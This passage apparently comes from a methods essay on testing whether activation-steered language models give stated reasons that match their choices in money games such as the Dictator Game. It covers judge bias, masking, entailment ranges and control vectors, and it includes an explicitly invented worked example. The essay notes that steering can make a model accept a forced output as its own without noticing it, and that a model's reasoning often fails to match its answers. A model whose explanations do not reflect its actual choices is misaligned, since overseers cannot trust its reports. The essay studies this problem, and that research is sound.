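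Claude Opus 4.1 was best at noticing an injected thought when the vector was added about two thirds of the way through its layers. With forced words, adding the vector was most effective at making the model accept the word as intentional a little past halfway, and it had no such effect at two thirds. Noticing an outside influence and recognising an action as one's own may therefore depend on different mechanisms, and a vector could make a model accept a choice as intentional without making it notice anything odd.

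People make a similar mistake with their own choices. In *Failure to Detect Mismatches Between Intention and Outcome in a Simple Decision Task* (2005), Petter Johansson, Lars Hall and colleagues showed people pairs of photographed faces and asked which was more attractive. In some trials they used sleight of hand to give people the photograph they had rejected, then asked them to explain their choice. People noticed at most about a quarter of these swaps. In the rest, they explained a choice they had not made, and some cited details, such as earrings, that only the face in front of them had. The researchers called this choice blindness.

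Those reasons cannot have produced the original choice, because they describe a face the person did not choose. Claude did not choose its forced words either. But a steered model does choose how much to give, even though a researcher has influenced the choice, and a reason it writes beforehand can be part of what produces the amount.

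## How to test agreement in a steered model

Researchers can test agreement better than Sun and Zhang did by running the model in much the same way but scoring it quite differently. This section uses a $100 Dictator Game and an altruism vector as its example, but the same steps work for other traits and for any game with a countable choice.

### What to settle before the first run

The researcher first writes down the prompts, the number of runs and which choices count as more of the trait. A larger gift in the Dictator Game is clearly more altruistic, but some of the forgiveness games had no obvious scale. A researcher who chooses a scale after seeing the results can make almost any of them look like agreement.

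One kind of situation may not be enough to define the trait. *SteerCheck* (Luo, Liang and Xuan, 2026) tested a vector meant to stop models from agreeing with mistaken users. Across two models and two scoring methods, the vector improved scores for correcting mistaken users in all four combinations. In three of them, it also worsened scores with users who were right, so it may simply have made the models more likely to disagree. A similar check for altruism is a version of the game in which every dollar sent costs the other player a dollar. An altruistic model should send nothing in this version, while a model that the vector has merely made more likely to choose large numbers would send more.

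The researcher also needs to check whether the wording of the answer affects the result. In *What Does Activation Steering Control?*, Gao, Peng and colleagues (2026) built vectors from multiple-choice questions about whether a behaviour is taboo, normal or expected, always using the same letter for each label. They then reassigned the letters without changing the vectors. In all five new arrangements, the vectors pushed more strongly towards the old letter than towards the intended label. On a second set of questions, about everyday moral judgements, the vectors followed the label instead, so the researcher has to test each case. In a money game, the researcher can do this by asking half of the runs how many dollars the model will give and the other half how many it will keep.

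The layer and coefficients also have to be chosen using prompts that are not in the final test. In *How Far Can You Steer?*, Raj (2026) chose settings for seven behaviours in four models on one set of questions, then tested the same settings on new questions. The effect on behaviour was almost unchanged, with an average gain in probability of 0.125 on the old questions and 0.124 on the new ones. Damage to other abilities was harder to predict. Of 24 settings that had seemed to lower scores on three general benchmarks by at most one percentage point, only 9 both stayed within that limit and kept their effect on behaviour.

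Raj, and Gao and colleagues, also found that a vector's effect on multiple-choice answers may not appear in free text. In Gao and colleagues' test, a published refusal vector strongly raised the probability of the refusing answer but did not make the model refuse more in open-ended replies. A researcher should therefore not compare the choice from a multiple-choice prompt with the reasons from an essay prompt.

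### Coefficients and curved responses

A researcher can't calculate the right steering coefficient from the vector. Across 50 behaviours, *What Can We Actually Steer?* found no relation between how far apart the positive and negative examples were and how well the vector worked. The researcher therefore has to test a range of coefficients, and two or three are too few because the effect often doesn't change linearly with the coefficient.

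Bigelow, Wurgaft and colleagues (2025), in *Belief Dynamics Reveal the Dual Nature of In-Context Learning and Activation Steering*, asked Llama-3.1-8B whether it would say various statements typical of, for instance, a narcissist. As they increased the coefficient, the probability of the matching answer followed an S-shaped curve. They explain this by supposing that steering adds a constant amount to the log odds. If *p* is the probability of the answer and *c* the coefficient, then

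log(*p* / (1 − *p*)) = *a* · *c* + *b*

where *b* depends on the unsteered model and the prompt, and *a* on the strength of the vector.

If *a* is 2 and *b* is −6 for cooperation in a Prisoner's Dilemma, the model cooperates in about 0.2%, 2%, 12% and 50% of runs at coefficients of 0, 1, 2 and 3. A researcher who stopped at 1 would see almost no change in cooperation. If the trait score had already risen by then, steering would seem to change the model's words but not its choices, even though the vector was acting steadily on both. For choices between two moves, comparing log odds is better, since here they rise in a straight line from −6 to 0.

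The formula fitted averages from yes-or-no questions well, with a correlation of 0.98 between predicted and observed probabilities. Nobody has shown that it fits amounts of money. It also stops fitting at large coefficients, beyond 1.5 in either direction in some tests and beyond 3 in others. Testing five or more coefficients, including 0 and values of both signs, would usually reveal a curve. Negative steering was irregular in the money games, so its results should be fitted with separate slopes.

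### Varying the order of choice and reasons

The experiment needs three formats: the choice alone, the choice followed by reasons, and reasons followed by the choice. *Can Large Language Models Represent Urban Publics?* (2026) compared these formats in unsteered models, using a survey experiment on affordable housing. When models chose before explaining, they mostly made the same choices as when they gave no explanation.

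| Model | Choice first: same as choice alone | Reasons first: same as choice alone |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen | 96.4% | 79.4% |
| Phi | 79.4% | 70.3% |
| Gemma | 98.6% | 64.7% |

When Phi gave reasons first, 15.3% of its choices became less supportive of the housing and 14.4% became more supportive. Its average answer therefore hardly moved, and comparing only the averages would have hidden a change in nearly a third of its choices.

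The order of answer and explanation matters less in some tasks. In *Reasoning or Rationalization?* (2026), three models checked facts with the verdict before or after the justification, and accuracy differed by less than three percentage points, but similar accuracy can hide changes in individual answers. Choices between gambles seem more sensitive. *Mind the (DH) Gap!* (2026) reports that conversational models chose differently when asked for an explanation, although more than half of the reasoning models were stable.

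Each steered run therefore needs an unsteered comparison in the same format. Comparing results across formats also gives a rough indication of whether writing reasons affects the choice. If the vector raises the average gift by $30 in all three formats, it can work without the model writing reasons. If it raises the gift only when reasons come first, it may be acting through the written reasons, which the two-by-two design can test directly.

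### Extracting the choice and masking it

The model should begin or end its answer with a labelled line, such as "GIFT: 40", that a short program can read. This avoids the false mismatches that a phrase search produced in the poker study, and it gives the judge one less task. To measure say-do agreement, the program can also collect any amount the model announces in its reasoning and compare it with the labelled line.

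The researcher should report the share of answers without a valid line at every coefficient. Leaving these answers out can bias the comparison, because strong steering may break the ones in which the model's choice was least certain. Some of Raj's steered models produced text that never ended, even with a longer limit. When this happened, Raj removed the matched set of answers to that prompt (steered up, steered down and unsteered). This removed 12 of the 288 sets, all of them from Llama 3.1.

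Next, the researcher hides the choice by using a program to replace the labelled line and every announced amount with a neutral marker. The program leaves numbers that belong to the rules, such as the $100 at stake. The researcher also needs a list of words like "half" or "everything", and a person to check for them. Masking stops the text from getting a higher rating merely because the gift is larger. The choice itself probably affected the ratings in Sun and Zhang's study, where the judge marked down every defection.

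Irrelevant information also easily sways judges. *BiasScope* (2026) lists a tendency to overlook bad arguments when the conclusion is correct. In *Variance-Aware LLM Annotation for Strategy Research* (2026), naming a famous investor or entrepreneur as a backer changed a language model's ratings of business models by 12 to 13 percentage points. The judge should therefore not receive the steering coefficient or vector either.

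Masking works imperfectly when the size of the gift is part of the argument. If a model writes that a small first step would rebuild trust, removing "small" destroys the reason, but keeping it reveals much of the choice. It seems better to keep such words and report results separately for the texts that contain them.

### A range of amounts for entailment

A judge who sees the reasons and the chosen gift together may find a way to make them fit, so it is safer to hide the gift and ask what choice the judge expects from the reasons. *The Chain Holds, the Answer Folds* (2026) uses this approach for multiple-choice questions. Its judge reads only the reasoning, without the question or the correct answer, and names the letter the reasoning reached, or "N" if there was none.

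When the choice is an amount of money to give, the reader can estimate the amount from the stated reasons, along with the lowest and highest amounts those reasons would support. The choice fails the entailment test if it falls outside this range. Reasons about rebuilding trust cautiously might support anything from $10 to $50, so giving $30 would pass and giving $90 would fail. If the text argues for two incompatible amounts or contradicts itself, the reader should record that separately, since any choice would then fit some part of it. *Beg to Differ* (2025) provides categories for such texts.

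The experimenter has to remove any stated amounts from the reasoning before a model reads it to predict the choice. *The Last Word Often Wins* (2026) argues that a model reading a chain of thought mostly follows an explicit statement of the answer, whatever the earlier steps imply. If so, the reader model would copy the amount from "so I will give $40" instead of inferring it from the argument.

The trait score and the range should come from separate requests. *Anchoring Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge Systems* (2026) studies how earlier scores influence a judge that can see them. Neither an explicit warning nor step-by-step reasoning reduced the influence in the paper's numerical task.

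### Choosing a judge and checking it against people

If the model that filters the training texts scores flowery language as altruism, the steering vector will produce flowery language, and the same model will rate that output as altruistic. Sun and Zhang acknowledge this circularity. The model that judges the steered output should therefore come from a different family than both the steered model and the filtering model.

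A judge model's bias towards its own family can be measured. Awuni, Achenie and colleagues (2026), in *Who Judges Matters*, had four families of open models judge pairs of answers from all four. They compared different judges' support for the same family's answers, so that better answers would not be mistaken for favouritism. Judges gave answers from their own family 3.4 to 8.4 percentage points more support than the other judges did. *Chain-of-Models* (2026) reports that having a second model from the same family check the judge removes only part of its bias.

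Awuni and colleagues also found that swapping the order of the two answers reversed the verdict in 55.4% of cases. Rating one text at a time avoids this problem. A researcher who prefers to compare pairs should show each pair in both orders.

A second judge is a useful check but does not settle whether either is right. *ORBIT* (2026) had GPT-4o-mini and Claude Sonnet 4.6 score the same answers from a steered Qwen-2.5-7B, and their trait scores correlated at 0.775. People have to rate a sample as well. The published comparisons with people vary a great deal:

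- Three experts' ratings correlated with the judges' at 0.91 on average in *PERSONA* (2026), which steers personality traits.
- *MetaSteer* (2026) reports agreement of about 0.70, on a scale where 1 is perfect, from 50 steered outputs and a single human rater.
- *Persistent Personas?* (2025) found a kappa of 0.96 for one kind of judgement and 0.12 for another, with the same human rater.
- In Luo and colleagues' study, three raters agreed almost perfectly about whether steered models had corrected a user. The automatic judge scored 0.562 on a measure where the researchers had required 0.80, so they did not rely on it.

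Some high agreement rates come from easy cases. Moskvoretskii and colleagues report that people agreed with their judge 91% of the time on pairs where the judge had scored one text below 20 and the other above 70. This is little evidence of whether the judge can tell a 55 from a 65, and moderate steering often makes differences of that size.

A judge that agrees with people in one setting may also not agree with them in another. *Does Reasoning Improve Psychological Depth in Large Language Models?* (2026) used a judge that had earlier agreed well with people about the depth of stories. On newer stories, the judge preferred those by reasoning models in 59 of 60 pairs, while people's votes favoured them only 58% of the time. Steered text is unusual, so a judge that works on ordinary answers needs testing again on steered ones.

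The sample that people rate should include equal numbers of texts from every coefficient. If the judge scores all texts 10 points too high, the slope of its scores will still be correct. But if stronger steering makes the language grander and the judge adds 5 points for each unit of the coefficient as a result, the slope will be 5 points per unit too steep. Comparing the judge's slope with that of the human ratings would reveal this error, but an overall correlation between the two sets of scores might not.

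### Five measures

Let *T* be the trait score of a masked text and *Y* the choice, with higher numbers meaning more of the trait. The first measure is how fast each changes with the coefficient, relative to how much it varies without steering:

*B*(*T*) = (slope of *T* against *c*) / (standard deviation of *T* at *c* = 0)

*B*(*Y*) = (slope of *Y* against *c*) / (standard deviation of *Y* at *c* = 0)

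Dividing by the unsteered spread puts points and dollars on a common scale, but degrees of change can still be hard to compare. If a model gives almost exactly $50 every time, its spread is tiny, so even a small change in its gifts looks very large. The raw slopes therefore belong next to the standardised ones. If the unsteered gifts do not vary at all, only the raw slope can be calculated.

*Sign agreement* holds if the slopes *B*(*T*) and *B*(*Y*) are both positive or both negative. If the uncertainty interval around either slope includes zero, the result is undecided.

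The *correlation within a coefficient*, *r*(*c*), is the correlation between *T* and *Y* among answers to the same prompt at the same coefficient. It shows whether answers with warmer texts also tend to have larger gifts when the steering is the same.

*Reader error* is the average distance between the gift that a reader predicts from the masked reasons and the actual gift:

*E* = average of |predicted gift − actual gift|

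This number needs a baseline, since anyone could predict the gifts of a model that always gives $50. One baseline is how well a reader predicts the gifts after seeing the game but not the reasons. Another is how well the average gift at that coefficient predicts each gift.

Finally, the *rate of entailment failures* is

*M*(*c*) = (choices outside the supported range at *c*) / (answers at *c*)

Reader error adapts an older test of explanations called counterfactual simulatability. *Do Models Explain Themselves?* (2023) has people read a model's answer and explanation, then infer what the model would answer to other inputs. A good explanation should let people make these inferences, and the inferences should match what the model does. *Not All Explanations Simulate Equally* (2026) has the reader predict twice, first without the explanation and then with it, so the improvement measures what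 the explanation added. *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?* (2026) makes the same comparison with both people and model judges.

The original version is also worth running. A reader sees that the steered model gave $50 and said it did so because the other player was poor, then predicts how much it would give a rich player. The researcher then runs that game with the same steering coefficient. This tests whether the stated reasons help predict what the steered model does in new cases, whereas predicting a hidden choice tests whether the reasons fit that choice.

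### A worked example

The data below are invented. The model gives four answers at each of four coefficients, and each cell shows the masked text's score and the gift.

| Coefficient | Answer 1 | Answer 2 | Answer 3 | Answer 4 | Average | Entailment failures |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10, $10 | 10, $20 | 30, $10 | 30, $20 | 20, $15 | 1 of 4 |
| 1 | 30, $20 | 30, $30 | 50, $20 | 50, $30 | 40, $25 | 0 of 4 |
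| 2 | 50, $30 | 50, $40 | 70, $30 | 70, $40 | 60, $35 | 1 of 4 |
| 3 | 70, $40 | 70, $50 | 90, $40 | 90, $50 | 80, $45 | 2 of 4 |

For each unit of the coefficient, the average score rises by 20 points and the average gift by $10. Without steering, every score lies 10 points from its average and every gift $5 from its average, so the standard deviations are 10 and 5 (dividing by the number of answers). Therefore

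*B*(*T*) = 20 / 10 = 2 and *B*(*Y*) = 10 / 5 = 2

The slopes have the same sign and are equal when standardised. Across all 16 answers, the correlation between score and gift is 0.83. By these measures, the model's words closely match its choices.

Within each coefficient, however, the correlation is exactly zero. At a coefficient of 3, the two cooler texts come with gifts of $40 and $50, and so do the two warmer ones. The other rows follow the same pattern, so knowing that a text is warmer than others written at the same coefficient doesn't help us predict its gift.

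The pooled correlation is high because the coefficient raises both quantities. When every coefficient has the same number of answers, the covariance, which is the numerator of the correlation, splits into two parts:

pooled covariance = (average covariance within coefficients) + (covariance of the averages) = 0 + 250

The scores have a variance of 600 and the gifts a variance of 150, so the correlation is 250 / √(600 × 150) = 0.83. All of this correlation comes from the averages in the last column. Similarly, shoe size correlates with reading ability among schoolchildren of different ages, but much less among children of the same age. Adding stronger steering coefficients would raise the pooled correlation further, even if each text were no more closely related to its own gift.

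Suppose a reader predicts a gift of $10 from texts that score 10, $20 from those that score 30, and so on up to $50 for a score of 90, with an average error of $5. Someone who always guessed the overall average of $30 without seeing the reasons would have an average error of $10. But guessing the average gift at each coefficient also gives an error of $5, so the reasons helped the reader only by revealing how strongly the researcher had steered the model.

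Counting entailment failures reveals errors that the other measures miss. At a coefficient of 3, one text argues for giving at least half but comes with a gift of $40, and another argues for keeping the larger share but comes with a gift of $50. These errors go in opposite directions, so they cancel in the averages. The failure rate is 50%, compared with 25% without steering, but each rate is based on four answers, so a difference of one failure could easily be chance.

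The measures can also disagree in the opposite direction. Suppose the scores stay the same, but the unsteered model transfers $40 with its two cooler texts and $50 with its two warmer ones, and every transfer falls by $10 with each step. *B*(*T*) is still 2 but *B*(*Y*) is −2, so sign agreement fails. The pooled correlation is −0.67, although the correlation within each coefficient is 1. A model steered towards forgiveness could behave like this if the vector made all its texts warmer and all its transfers smaller, while warmer texts still came with larger transfers at each coefficient.

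### When a low correlation means little

Four answers are enough to show the arithmetic but far too few for an experiment. With 100 answers at a coefficient, a true correlation of zero will usually come out between −0.2 and 0.2. Errors by the judge also pull the correlation towards zero:

observed correlation = true correlation × √(reliability of the score)

Reliability is the share of the variation in scores that is not noise. If it is 0.5, a true correlation of 0.6 shows up as 0.42. Agreement between two judges within a single coefficient gives a rough estimate of reliability. ORBIT's figure of 0.775 may be too high for this purpose because it pools answers from several steering methods, and judges agree more easily when texts differ widely.

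A narrow range of values has a similar effect. Luo and colleagues measured how closely each of 960 control vectors aligned with the real one and how strongly it affected the model. The rank correlation between the two was 0.785 overall but only 0.157 among the purely random vectors. Those vectors were all nearly at right angles to the real one, so their alignment varied too little to show much correlation. If a steered model always gives between $48 and $52, *r*(*c*) is equally uninformative, and reader error is the better measure.

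### Controls

Random vectors of the same length are the basic control, but their effects vary between studies. Raj compared each of 109 steering settings with 20 random vectors, which had almost no effect on average. Luo and colleagues found that random vectors produced 26.5% of the real vector's effect. In *Narrative Lookahead in LLMs* (2026), a single random direction lowered the outcome under study by 6.6 and 7.8 percentage points at two strengths. *Angular Steering* (2025), which rotates activations within a plane, reports little effect from random planes in five models but erratic changes in a sixth. A test therefore needs more than one random vector, run on the same model as the real vector.

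Vectors of equal length can disrupt a model by different amounts, so Luo and colleagues adjusted each random vector until it changed the model's next-word probabilities on unrelated prompts as much as the real vector did. They found the 26.5% using this stricter comparison.

Another common control rebuilds the vector after randomly swapping which answer in each training pair counts as showing the trait. This can leave some of the trait in the vector. A quarter of the vectors that Luo and colleagues made this way had a cosine similarity above 0.5 with the original. If such a vector also increases the model's gifts, it may do so because it still contains altruism. The researcher should report both its effect and its similarity to the original.

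A vector for an *unrelated trait*, such as humour, is a different kind of control because it does carry meaning. It tests whether any change of style alters the gifts or stops the reasons from matching them. Vectors that point in unrelated directions may still affect the same behaviour, so the researcher has to measure whether they do. Raj steered one behaviour and measured another in 1,176 combinations, and found a correlation of only 0.29 between the similarity of the two vectors and the effect.

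In the *placebo task*, which has the same format as the game, the model chooses a number between 0 and 100 that affects nobody. If the altruism vector raises this number as much as it raises gifts, its effect on gifts is probably not due to altruism.

Researchers should compute every measure for the control vectors too. A random vector that damages the model may raise the rate of entailment failures without changing the average gift. In that case, only the additional failures under the altruism vector could be due to altruism, and only if the two vectors disrupt the model equally.

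The unsteered failure rate has to be subtracted too:

excess failures = *M*(*c*) − *M*(0)

The baseline rate of mismatch between reasoning and answer can be high, even without steering. *A minimal probe of task modeling in language models* (2026) examined 697 wrong answers that unsteered models gave to counting problems. In 434 of them, a reader could not derive the model's answer from its visible reasoning. Such mismatches may be rarer or more common in games with no correct answer, so the baseline has to be measured in the same game used to test the steered model.

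### Setting a coherence threshold

Strong steering can break a model's text, and including broken text in the analysis will produce many mismatches that have nothing to do with altruism. *Information-Theoretic Design of Sparse Autoencoder-Based Steering* (2026) deals with this by connecting the points in its graphs only where a score for fluency and format exceeds 4.0, while still showing the other points. Fixing the threshold in advance prevents researchers from choosing the one that gives the neatest result.

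The definition of coherence matters more than the exact threshold. Sun and Zhang's coherence score ignored logic, while ORBIT's includes internal consistency. Filtering by ORBIT's definition would remove some answers whose reasons do not fit the choice, so the remaining answers would look more consistent than the model is. When testing agreement, the filter should cover only grammar, fluency and whether the answer is about the game.

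It is also better to drop a whole coefficient than to drop individual answers. Suppose 40 of 100 answers at a coefficient of 5 are unreadable. The other 60 are those the vector damaged least, so their failure rate is a poor measure of how the model behaves at that strength. A rule such as "use a coefficient only if at least 95% of its answers pass" avoids this selection.

A steered model can lose ability and still write fluently. In *Does Steering Break Your Model?*, Yang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) scored fluency, relevance and the intended effect separately for 23 methods of changing a model's behaviour, and found that the side effects of steering generally grew with the intended effect. Raj's settings had stayed within a limit of three percentage points on general benchmarks, but they lowered accuracy on school mathematics problems by about 10 points on average, although most individual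 drops were within the margin of error. In the Trust Game, a model that can no longer triple $20 may give an amount that does not follow from its reasons. Asking it a few questions about the rules under the same steering would detect such a loss.

Yang, Jiang and colleagues also found that no steering method had a stronger effect than a good prompt without causing more side effects. A prompted condition is therefore a useful comparison. The researcher can word a request for generosity so that it raises the average gift by as much as the vector does, and then compare the failure rates. If the rates are equal, the mismatches probably come from pushing the model towards generosity by any method, rather than specifically from adding a vector to its activations.

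### What the protocol cannot show

Even if the stated reasons agreed perfectly with the choice, the cause of the choice would still be unknown, because a model could choose $50 first and then write reasons that support exactly $50. Testing for that requires the two-by-two design.

A choice can also pass the entailment measure when it rests on an invented premise, so a separate judge should check each premise against the prompt. None of the measures can assess reasoning that a model does not write down.

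A test may find no excess failures because it is too weak to detect them. Luo and colleagues recommend checking what a test can detect before drawing a negative conclusion, in their case by planting vectors with a known similarity to the real one. Here, the researcher can plant mismatches by taking unsteered answers, pairing some of the arguments for keeping the money with large gifts, and mixing these pairs in with the other answers. If the reader misses half of the planted mismatches, the true failure rate under steering could be twice the measured one.
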